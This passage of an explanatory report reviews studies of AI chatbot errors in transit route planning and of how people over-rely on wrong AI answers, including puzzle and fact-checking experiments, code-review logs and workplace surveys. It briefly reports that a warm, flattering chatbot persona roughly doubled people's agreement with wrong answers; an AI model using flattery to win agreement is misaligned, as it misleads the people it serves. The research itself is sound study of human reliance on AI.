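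For models working alone, most mismatches look like real errors. Guo and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's connected routes that didn't match the reference. About 20% were identical to another route that Amap's engine offered for the same query, but only 55% began and ended within reach of the traveller, even with limits of 3 km on foot and 10 km by taxi. Combined with the connectivity figure, this means roughly 60% of GPT-5.4's answers contained a broken link or an unreachable stop, about 20% were routes the engine also offered, and the rest could be errors or valid alternatives.

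The comparison also relies on Amap's data and route ranking, which favors any model that uses Amap's interface. An operator's own records would be more neutral. This bias matters more for the exact-match rate than for connectivity, since two companies may rank routes differently but should agree on which stations a subway line serves.

### An 81-minute journey reported as 23 minutes

In *ChatPlanner*, Yang, Xue and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5 as a baseline for their own route planner. The test covered times and walking as well as stations and lines. In September 2025 they gave the model 45 requests to get from one London location to another by a certain time. The model had to work out the places and the time, then call a tool that queried Google Maps. If the tool returned nothing valid, the model was to search the web for routes on two other journey planners, Moovit and Rome2Rio.

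GPT-5 offered 52 routes. The team checked them against Google Maps, Citymapper and Transport for London's data and judged 18 (35%) feasible, meaning a traveller could complete the trip. By a count of the team's published cases, 17 of the 45 requests received at least one feasible route.

The most common fault, in 19 of the 52 options, was an invalid or incomplete route. GPT-5 gave London Bridge instead of Waterloo as the place to change. It assigned real buses, such as the 13 and the 73, to stretches they don't serve. One answer began at Marble Arch without directions for getting there, and another left out the final bus.

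In 13 options the problem was the name of a station or stop. For example, "Dixon Way" was too ambiguous for the tool to resolve. The model should have asked which Dixon Way the traveller meant, but it seems harsh to blame it entirely for these cases, because a person at an information desk would also have to ask.

Nine options had wrong or missing times. In the worst, GPT-5 reported a journey of 81 to 90 minutes as 23 minutes, and the bus it recommended didn't reach the destination. Another nine gave the wrong length for a walk or left it out, including a 20-minute walk between two parts of a trip. Some options had more than one fault, so the counts for each fault add up to more than the 34 infeasible routes.

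Yang and colleagues trace the failures to several points in the process. The model sometimes sent Google Maps a malformed request, despite having a template to follow. When it searched the web instead, it had to extract a route from a cluttered page and could miss a step. It also made mistakes when summarising results it had retrieved. Ambiguous names don't account for most of the failures. Excluding the 13 options with ambiguous names, only 18 of the remaining 39 (46%) were feasible.

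The 35% is a rough figure. If the 52 trips were drawn independently from a larger set of London trips, the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 48%. The grading is also inconsistent. One route was graded infeasible for leaving out a 15-minute walk, but leaving out a 16-minute walk didn't disqualify another. A third failed because GPT-5 listed a two-minute walk as ten minutes, an error that would only have made the traveller early.

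The grading is lenient in other places. Every request specified an arrival time, but a route could count as feasible even if it got the traveller there late. GPT-5 gave 25 minutes for a trip that takes 41, and told the traveller to leave half an hour too late for another. Both are among the 18 options graded feasible. Only 10 of the 52 options had no recorded fault. The 35% feasibility rate may therefore overstate how many options would work for someone who has to arrive on time.

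GPT-5 is also an old model, and the people who graded it had built the system it was compared with. A newer model might do much better. The test is still useful because a traveller can look for each kind of fault it lists.

### Why one tool test went so much better than the other

In the Chinese test, models with a routing tool produced connected routes about 97% of the time, while in London only 35% of routes were feasible. The models in the Chinese test were newer, but differences between the tasks probably matter more. The queries from Guo and colleagues included coordinates, so the models didn't have to guess which of several places with the same name the traveller meant. The candidates came from a single interface in a regular format, so the models didn't need to search web pages. A route also counted as connected whatever its duration or walking time, whereas in London problems with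 either could make a route infeasible.

An older system, TransitGPT, required less copying by the model. A language model translated a question about a timetable into code, which then ran on the operator's GTFS files, so the departure time came straight from the file. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-4o completed 74% of 100 such tasks correctly, and 90% when it also had worked examples and feedback on its errors. Code that runs without error can still pick the wrong day or stop.

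A chatbot that cites Google Maps has shown at most that it consulted Google Maps, and it may still have reported the result incorrectly. The traveller in the 81-minute case could have found the correct journey time by opening the same service the model had used. This check takes little effort, and it works even though the source is the same, because the error arose after the model had called the tool.

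### Leaving the route to an algorithm

Yang and colleagues' ChatPlanner uses a language model only for the conversation. A small model trained for the purpose extracts the origin, destination, arrival time and any preferences from the request. A program matches the place names to stops in the timetable database, and an exact search algorithm called RAPTOR finds the routes.

The version of RAPTOR used here works backwards in rounds from the destination and the required arrival time. The first round finds the stops from which a single vehicle reaches the destination in time. The second finds the stops from which a traveller can reach one of those, and so on. A route found in round $N$ therefore has $N-1$ changes. Because the algorithm combines only trips in the timetable, it can't return a route that has the number 13 bus running down a street it doesn't serve.

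On the same 45 requests, ChatPlanner offered 73 routes, of which 99% were feasible. It made no errors in times, lines or walking, and misidentified a station in 1% of routes. This accuracy is mostly due to its design. The absence of timetable errors shows that the algorithm accurately reproduced its timetable for June to December 2024, but does not show that London's buses still ran to it.

ChatPlanner also offers less crowded or safer routes on request, but it had no real data on crowding or safety. Yang and colleagues state that they drew each station's levels from a random distribution, and they propose replacing them with measurements. Until then, the algorithm finds the exact best route for made-up values, so an answer can have exact departure times while its claim about crowding has no basis.

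The language model can still spoil the result at the first step, when it extracts the origin, destination and time from the traveller's request. In a separate test, 12 people wrote 120 travel requests in their own words. Two small models without special training extracted these details exactly as required in only 48% and 61% of the requests. After training, and with similar requests supplied as examples, both reached about 98%. If the extracted details are wrong, the algorithm returns a valid route for a different journey. A traveller should therefore check the origin, destination and time the system has extracted before looking at the route.

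A valid route may be unusable for a particular person. Yang and colleagues describe a wheelchair user travelling from Farringdon to Bow Road. A search that considered only travel time and changes returned a direct route that relied on a station without step-free access. Li and colleagues recommend independently checking accessibility, connections and current service alerts before using a transit answer.

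Guo and colleagues instead trained small models to produce routes without a map or routing engine. Their training data included nearly 13 million planning sessions from Amap. One model with four billion parameters produced connected routes 97.0% of the time, and 71.0% of those matched the reference. This is about as well as the large models did with Amap's interface.

But the model did worse than average in places that few people ask about. For journeys starting in the least requested 5% of areas, connectivity fell to 89.8% and the match rate to 38.2%. Someone planning a trip from an outlying village therefore has more reason to check the route than the average suggests. Guo and colleagues recommend validating the model's routes before relying on them.

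### Errors in the operator's own files

Sometimes the model copies the data correctly, but the data is wrong. Devunuri and Lehe (2024) ran a standard validation program on 632 American feeds for *A Survey of Errors in GTFS Static Feeds from the United States*. The program found at least one violation of the GTFS rules in 132 of them (21%), and most of those feeds had just one kind of error.

That figure doesn't mean that a fifth of American timetables are wrong, because about half of the errors concerned an optional field that records how far along its path a vehicle has travelled, and more than a fifth were in the fare files. Some errors are trivial, such as a fare of "2" where the rules require "2.00", which a journey planner can read anyway. Others could affect a traveller, such as a timetable that refers to a stop missing from the list of stops, or data that assigns one bus to two trips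 at the same time.

The other 79% are not necessarily right, because the program checks the files against the format's rules and not against the streets. In the feed for Dallas, the path of bus route 421 missed Junius Street, where the bus runs. The program issued only a warning that two stops were more than 100 metres from the path, and Devunuri and Lehe found the cause by looking at the map. The outdated 17:30 descent from Mount Misen would also pass validation if someone entered it in the correct format.

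The operator's data is still the best check a traveller has on a chatbot's answer. These findings are no reason to prefer the chatbot, which may well have learned from the same files. They matter more to a developer measuring how often a model is right. If the reference data contains errors, the developer will count answers that repeat them as correct and mark the true answers wrong.

### Scheduled and actual service

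Like the ropeway's timetable, which can't show that wind has stopped the cabins, a GTFS schedule shows only the planned service. One of GPT-5's feasible routes in London had what Yang and colleagues called a very tight transfer. If a change allows three minutes and the first bus is four minutes late, the traveller misses the connection, even though every time in the answer was correct. On the last service of the evening, that could mean a taxi home. Published data can also list a station as step-free while its lift is out of order.

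Live data can reveal such problems, but it also contains errors. Devunuri and Lehe cite a 2018 test by Sean Barbeau that found errors in 54 of 78 GTFS Realtime feeds. That count is old and, like the 21%, includes violations that no passenger would notice.

There is little evidence on how well AI systems handle live service. TransitGPT was tested only on static files. Li and colleagues reviewed 127 reports on language models in transport operations. Of these, 97 described tests offline or in simulation, and one described a trial in live operation, which concerned traffic signals. None documented sustained routine use.

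Outdated knowledge barely changes a model's average score. When Guo and colleagues retested their trained model about three months later without updating it, its match rate had fallen only from 71.0% to 69.9%. Most routes don't change in that time, but a passenger whose station has closed gets the old route, and the model can't output a new station until someone adds it to the vocabulary and retrains the model.

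Some questions can be settled only by looking at the railway itself. In July 2026, an AI inspection system on a train run by LNER, a British operator, flagged a possible rail defect. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată* (2026) reports that the image showed a snake crossing the track. Anyone looking at the image could have spotted the mistake, which no timetable or network file would have revealed. LNER announced no disruption.

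LNER has good reason to tolerate occasional false alarms. By its account, a track problem that a driver reported in January 2026 led to more than 10,000 minutes of delays. A week later, one of its automated camera systems found a minor fault near Retford, and engineers repaired it overnight without delaying a train. The company chose both examples, and they don't show how many false alarms engineers have to check for each real fault.

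## Experiments on how people treat wrong AI answers

The transit tests counted how often AI systems get a journey wrong, but not how often a traveller would believe the wrong answer. To measure that, experimenters need to know which answers are wrong, so they usually supply the errors themselves. Participants work through a set of questions with an AI system that answers some correctly and others incorrectly, and nobody tells them which. The experimenters can then count how often participants accept a wrong answer (over-reliance) or reject a right one (under-reliance).

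Better experiments include a group that answers the same questions without AI, because a person who accepts a wrong AI answer might have got the question wrong anyway. In a hypothetical example, 60% of people answer a question correctly on their own, and 40% do after seeing a wrong AI answer. The wrong answer lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though up to 60% of people accept it.

### Puzzles with a chatbot on the page

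*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how people treat wrong AI answers, with 1,372 people in total. The experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

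Participants with AI access had a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page as each puzzle, and using it was optional. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

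The over-reliance rate of about 80% covers only cases where participants chose to ask the AI. Dolan (2026) includes this condition in his news report, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, but it is easy to leave out. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready, so they accepted about 42% of all the available wrong answers (0.528 × 0.798).

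Even the 42% overstates the damage, because the planted error was the same one that people tend to make by themselves. The group without AI gives a way to correct for this. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. If the chatbot had no effect on people who left it closed, the whole drop came from the puzzles on which they opened it:

$$\frac{45.8 - 31.5}{0.528} \approx 27 \text{ points}.$$

In every 100 consultations that returned a wrong answer, people followed it about 80 times but solved only about 27 fewer puzzles than they would have without help. In most of the other cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. For every 100 consultations that returned a right answer, they solved about 46 more. So a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised average accuracy from 46% to roughly 51%.

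Confidence rose by more than that. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those who had faced more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about each puzzle separately, people were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A rating 10 points higher did go with 22% higher odds of being correct, but a person who feels sure after asking a chatbot can't tell from that whether its answer was wrong.

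### Whether "surrender" is the right word

Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning, and *cognitive offloading* as using a tool while continuing to think. To measure the two, they pooled all the cases in which people opened the chat and received a wrong answer. In 73.2% of these cases, people gave the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

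These labels describe how people thought, but they are based only on people's final answers. Someone who works on the bat-and-ball problem for a minute, arrives at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then sees that the chatbot agrees still counts as having surrendered, despite having thought about the problem. There may have been many such people, because the planted errors were the tempting wrong answers. The counts are therefore good evidence that people relied too much on the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they stopped thinking.

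In the pooled data, accuracy depended more on whether the chatbot was right for people who said they trusted AI. It depended less on this for people who did well on a two-minute reasoning test, and slightly less for people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but once they had opened it they weren't reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer. The questions about trust came after the puzzles, so some people may have reported more trust because they had just spent ten minutes relying on the chatbot.

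### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, included as a comparison without AI. On that puzzle, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Contrary to Shaw and Nave's expectation, time pressure didn't make people rely on the chatbot more. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9% without the limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). But they were less able to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure replaced only 6.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers with the right one, about 12 percentage points less than people without a limit.

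Hurried participants who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles solved 71.3% of the puzzles it answered correctly, far more than unhurried participants solved without it. They solved 12.1% of the puzzles it answered incorrectly. These participants had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the third experiment, with 450 people online, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither the rewards nor the feedback. The last two rows of the table cover only cases in which people opened the chat.

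| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance both fell, so people had become better at telling good advice from bad. General suspicion would have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey saw forecasters turn away from an algorithm after watching it err, but people here kept accepting the chatbot's right answers even when they could see that following it had just led them to get a puzzle wrong.

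However, the first and third rows of the table show that, without a bonus or feedback, people given a wrong AI answer scored 11.7 points below what they managed alone. With both, people tried harder and solved more puzzles with and without AI, but a wrong answer still left them 18.7 points below their unaided score. The increase could be chance, because the unaided figures come from a single puzzle per person, but there is no sign that the gap shrank.

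Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback only together, so their experiment doesn't show which one mattered. The difference is important to designers. An employer can reward accuracy, but a chatbot can't tell users right after each answer whether it was correct, because a system that could detect a wrong answer would have given the right one.

### Factual questions with the web at hand

A person can check a puzzle by doing arithmetic, but has to check the answer to a traveller's question on somebody else's website. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people factual questions and let them look up whatever they liked.

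Each of 199 online participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The page included a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 with its answer already displayed, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. Participants could also use other websites or chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

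Over the six questions, 87% of participants checked in some way at least once. This is a broad measure, because it includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. About 72% opened an outside page at least once, and between 62% and 64% did so on any given question. Yazan and colleagues conclude that over-reliance persists even when people can check. Their experiment had no group without web access, so it can't show whether web access reduced over-reliance, only that over-reliance remained with it.

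Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Not counting AI tools, 82 people visited websites on all six questions and 63 on none, together nearly three quarters of the participants. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit a website, though this experiment too measured trust after the task. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked wrong and right answers, as one would expect if the wording didn't reveal the errors.

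People visited websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They were also more likely to reject its answers to those questions, whether right or wrong, and this judgement slightly lowered their accuracy overall. A person who tries to guess where a chatbot is weak can therefore end up relying on it too little instead of too much.

### Why looking it up did not help

Visiting websites had no measurable connection with getting the answer right, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, and stopped looking as soon as one page agreed with it.

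That may be part of it, but the choice of questions is a simpler explanation. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and for each planted error they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. For a question on plant diversity, the chatbot's answer was Venezuela and the correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia list ranked Venezuela higher. A participant who checked that page would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

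In the cost rule's terms, the experiment kept $d$, the chance that a check catches the error, low for an ordinary web search. Its result applies to questions on which web sources are muddled. It gives no reason to doubt that checking the operator's page would have caught a wrong closing time, because that question has an authoritative source and most of the experiment's questions didn't. The answer key is arguable on one question, which asked for the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The key gives 2009, for France, although Estonia had already given internet access a legal basis in 2000.

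Participants who visited other AI tools got more answers right, and Yazan and colleagues recommend visiting them as a way to check. Two of their own results count against this advice. First, people who generally used more AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used them more than usual. This suggests that the advantage comes from differences between people rather than from checking. Second, the number of AI pages a person visited was clearly connected with accuracy when the chatbot was right, but had no reliable connection with it when the chatbot was wrong. Shared errors between models would produce this pattern, especially on questions chosen because chatbots tend to get them wrong.

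People who reported more familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check its answers more. They may have been better at judging what they found.

### A friendly tone

Half the participants in that experiment used a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. The content was otherwise the same. The warm group had roughly double the odds of agreeing with wrong answers ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$, $p = 0.03$). Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided what to trust, and those seven were split on whether it had made the chatbot more or less believable.

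A friendly tone may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, so whether it helps them would depend on whether the chatbot is right. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same, at 1.9 times the odds, and just missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.057$). Estimates that close are not evidence of a difference. When the chatbot was wrong, the effect of warmth on how many questions people got right was too small to distinguish from chance.

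### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

Participants in these experiments knew they were using a general chatbot. Many people now get AI answers on the website of an airline, a clinic or an employer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) ask whether people check these answers. If the ropeway company put a chatbot next to its timetable, a traveller could reasonably treat the chatbot's answer as the timetable and see nothing left to check it against.

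Blanchard and colleagues found hardly any direct evidence in their review. Most of the 18 studies they covered come from related settings such as AI-assisted search, quizzes and medical questions, so the review can't establish whether an organisation's name makes people check less. They point out that a company that warns of errors in a disclaimer may also advertise the same system as reliable, which could cancel out the warning. This is plausible but still needs to be tested.

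The review by Blanchard and colleagues is more useful for its distinction between scepticism, verification (attempted or successful) and reliance. A traveller may doubt the chatbot's 17:30 (scepticism), try to check it (verification), and keep or change plans as a result (reliance). Their table marks all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. If an experiment records only the final answer, researchers can't tell a traveller who never doubted the time from one who looked it up in the 2013 guide. The first might benefit from a prompt to check, while the second needs a better source.

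None of the 18 studies compared different types of content within one experiment, so they provide no evidence on whether people are warier of a departure time than of a café recommendation. People have good reason to be warier of the departure time, because a mistake there matters more.

### Do trick puzzles exaggerate the problem?

An obvious criticism of Shaw and Nave's experiments is that they combine trick questions with a chatbot instructed to mislead people. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments demonstrate the effect cleanly but don't cover all the ways people use AI. Far fewer people would presumably have accepted a less plausible answer, such as that the ball cost 37 cents.

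The puzzles also make errors easier to catch than they usually are. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), an interview with both researchers, Shaw notes that a little checking is enough to show that the chatbot's answer is wrong. When a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a shop, nothing in the answer reveals the error. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how often people accept wrong answers on other tasks.

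Yazan and colleagues' errors are closer to real ones. They asked the chatbot each question repeatedly until they had a right answer and a wrong one, then edited the wording lightly, so the mistakes were of a kind the model could make. The error rate of one in two was still artificial. They also showed participants the answer without being asked, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants had to open the chat. Shaw argues that researchers should leave that choice to the participant, because seeing an AI's answer is not the same as deciding to consult it. This difference in design also gives the two acceptance rates different denominators, so they should not be compared directly.

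Another experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review, by Liu and colleagues, used a task much like the one on Miyajima. Seventy-seven people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a language model that inserted plausible misinformation into its responses. People who relied on it heavily tended to copy whole paragraphs and not to read the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway, which a count of final answers would not have shown.

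Researchers can avoid planting errors only by letting the AI make its own. Bean and colleagues did this in a medical trial with 1,298 members of the public, which Blanchard and colleagues also summarise. Participants read one of ten descriptions of a patient, then had to name a relevant condition and decide what to do. Tested alone, the language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its usual resources. The main problem was that good information didn't reach people's answers, which could involve under-reliance or a badly described case as much as over-reliance. This kind of trial shows what happens under more natural conditions, but it can't measure the share of wrong answers that people accept.

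### Do people skip the check because so little is at stake?

In the first two experiments by Shaw and Nave, people earned no bonus for a right answer, so they had no financial reason to check the chatbot. The third experiment paid 20 cents for each right answer. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, a perfect check was worth an average of 10 cents per puzzle, not counting the lottery. At $15 an hour, that equals 24 seconds of a person's time, about enough to solve the bat-and-ball puzzle. Over-reliance fell by 22 points, so low stakes do explain some of it.

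It was still 57.7%. Not all of that was carelessness. Even with the bonus and feedback, people working alone got about 36% of puzzles wrong, so checking might have failed on those. Participants also gained nothing by admitting they didn't know, so someone with no idea of the answer might as well submit the chatbot's. A traveller who is unsure about the last ropeway, by contrast, can ask at the station or turn back early.

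There is less evidence from experiments with real losses. According to Yazan and colleagues, Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people followed AI advice against clear evidence even when doing so harmed themselves and others. None of these experiments exposed participants to a risk comparable to walking down a mountain in the dark.

### Is it sensible to follow an adviser that is usually right?

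Nave readily grants this one. When the AI is right, as it often is, he told The Capitol Forum, it makes sense to surrender to it. The figures from his own first experiment support him more strongly than he claims. Let $q$ be the share of puzzles for which the chatbot has the right answer. If people behaved the same way at every value of $q$, access to the chatbot would leave their accuracy unchanged when

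$$71.0\,q + 31.5\,(1-q) = 45.8,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.36$. Above that, people would do better with the chatbot than without it, even accepting as many wrong answers as they did. At 95% right, they would solve 69% of the puzzles instead of 46%. The threshold is this low because people do so badly on these puzzles alone, and it treats every mistake as equally costly, which the last ropeway of the day is not.

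Participants also had no way of knowing that this chatbot was wrong half the time. Anyone who had used ChatGPT before probably expected it to be right much more often, so following it was reasonable. Feedback could have corrected that expectation only slowly, because a participant who opened the chat on three of six puzzles would have seen one or two wrong answers, which is very little evidence for estimating an error rate.

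Skitka's simulator experiment is better evidence against this objection than any of the chatbot studies. The automated aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and the students followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid's good record explains why they used it, but by glancing at the gauges they could have kept its benefit and avoided most of the errors. Shaw and Nave's paid participants similarly rejected more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

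A chatbot experiment with realistic error rates would be expensive because most participants would never see a wrong answer. If 5% of answers were wrong, a person who asked about all seven puzzles would get 0.35 wrong answers on average. Planting errors in half the answers solves that problem. But people doing visual search miss more targets when targets are rare, and if they also miss more AI errors when errors are rare, planting so many may make over-reliance look lower than it is in ordinary use.

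## How often people check in ordinary use

In ordinary use, researchers don't plant errors as they can in an experiment, so they usually can't tell which accepted answers were wrong. They can still measure how often people check, by logging their actions or surveying them. Logs don't depend on memory, but they miss checks made elsewhere. For example, if a traveller gets a departure time from a chatbot and then checks it in the operator's app, the chat log won't show the check. A survey can capture such checks and the reasons for them, but people misremember, and few like to describe themselves as careless.

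Neither method shows how often people rely too much on AI, because the records below don't separate harmful cases from harmless ones in which someone skipped the check but the answer was right.

### References and chat logs

Many chatbots attach references to their answers, and researchers can easily log whether people open them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in nine systems. The students read answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and had to judge whether the answers were accurate. They used references most in ChatGPT, where the hover rate (resting the cursor on a reference) was about 22% and the click rate was about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references.

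The paper doesn't specify whether 12% is the share of references that students clicked or the share of answers in which they clicked a reference. ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer, so under the first reading students opened about 1.1 per answer on average, which is enough for a question about leaves. Under the second, they judged 88% of the answers without opening a source.

Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students accepted answers because the answers sounded plausible. But some students may have already known why leaves change colour, or seen enough in the preview that appears under the cursor. A search in another tab also wouldn't have counted as checking. When Yazan and colleagues recorded every page people visited, participants opened an outside page on more than 60% of questions. Twelve students doing a set task are a poor guide to ordinary users, although the instruction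 to judge accuracy should, if anything, have made them check more than usual.

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026) is closer to everyday use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and had a Claude model mark 11 behaviours as present or absent in each, including checking facts and asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning.

About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or a small app. People gave more instructions in these conversations; for example, they were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points), question the model's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

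Anthropic suggests that people may treat output as finished when it looks finished. It also offers two explanations that don't involve carelessness: accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing a web page, and people may test an app or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat. Testing outside the chat is a plausible explanation for code, because running code is the check that scientists who program report most often, and it wouldn't appear in the chat log. The two sets of conversations also differ in their tasks and probably in their users, so the comparison can't show that polished output makes people less careful.

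Anthropic also found that people who refined an answer over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning, and it advises users to keep the conversation going. Part of that link probably comes from length alone, because any behaviour has more chances to appear in a longer conversation. The sample also left out single exchanges, so it excludes people who took the first answer and left, such as a traveller who asks when the last ropeway leaves, reads "17:30" and closes the app.

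### More code than the reviewers could read

Software companies keep better records of checking than most workplaces. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and colleagues can comment on it, approve it or reject it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 pull requests per developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level, and about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

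The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a human commented on in review fell from about 39% to 21%, and the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The counts suggest that reviewers had not stopped bothering, despite the impression these percentages give. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the shares to every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the shares and the volume have roughly the same starting point.

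| | At the start | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the amount of code that no colleague had reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load mostly by approving without comment.

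Reviewers also didn't treat AI-written changes more casually than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance. These comparisons are rough because the changes the company labels as AI-written may differ in kind from the rest.

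The share of pull requests that the company accepted stayed nearly flat, and the share that undid an earlier change (a *revert*) fell slightly. The steady acceptance rate doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a company that relaxes its reviews will accept at least as much as before. The revert rate is better evidence, but developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. Developers can also fix a fault with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert.

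He and colleagues looked for such repairs too. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, which is about as much as the data can support, and say they can't rule out other problems, such as code that is harder to maintain.

Even when a pull request had no human review, the developer who submitted it may have read and run the AI's code first, which the review log doesn't show. An AI reviewer also looked at most changes, but it may have missed the same errors as the AI that wrote them.

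Evidence from public software projects is mixed. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it.

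*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but pull requests from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments. When a project accepts a pull request quickly, the timestamps aren't enough to tell whether the reviewer was careless or the change was small and easy to follow.

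### What the 66% figure counts

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report the widely cited figure that 66% of employees have relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of these, 32,352 were workers, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*.

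The question began "how often have you", with answers from "never" to "very often". The 66% includes everyone who didn't answer "never": about 24% said "rarely", and 42% said "sometimes", "often" or "very often". Students answered a similar question about their studies, and their figure of 76% includes 27% who said "rarely". Summaries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) give national figures of 51% for New Zealand and 57% for Australia.

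Someone who has checked every output but one still belongs in the 66%. Suppose that every worker has used AI for 100 tasks and skips the check with the same probability $s$ each time. The share who have skipped at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^{100},$$

which comes to 66% when $s$ is about 1.1%. Real workers differ from one another, and the 42% who chose "sometimes" or more suggest that skipping is much more common than that. But the headline figure alone is compatible with a workforce that checks almost everything.

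Employees also reported how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. About half said most of the time or always, and fewer than one in ten said never. These answers are consistent with the 66%, because a person who usually checks will sometimes use output unchecked.

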